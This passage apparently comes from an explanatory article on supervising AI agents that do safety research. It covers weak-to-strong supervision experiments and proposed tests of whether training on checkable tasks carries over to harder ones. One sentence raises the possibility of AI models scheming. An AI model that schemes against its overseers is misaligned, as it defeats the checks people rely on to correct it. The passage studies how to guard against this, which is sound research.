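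In experiments where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, researchers know the right answers, so they can measure whether good performance carries over. Kirgis and colleagues cite one such experiment in which AI agents developed better ways of training the stronger model and outperformed people in a limited comparison. Nobody has the right answers for the research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, so a developer can't directly measure whether training on easier tasks has worked.

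Greenblatt thinks that if AI models aren't scheming, methods that reliably carry good behaviour over to new tasks would probably solve most or all of the problem. He is less hopeful about companies collecting better ratings for commercially important tasks, because this may do little for safety research that is harder to check.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Developers could train an agent on ratings from non-experts, who might get help from an AI critic or judge the work in smaller parts, and then have experts grade the results. They could also test the agent on research completed after its training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the findings in training. Both tests need people who can recognise a good answer, so neither test can show directly whether a method still works when the agent's research is too advanced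 for any expert to judge.
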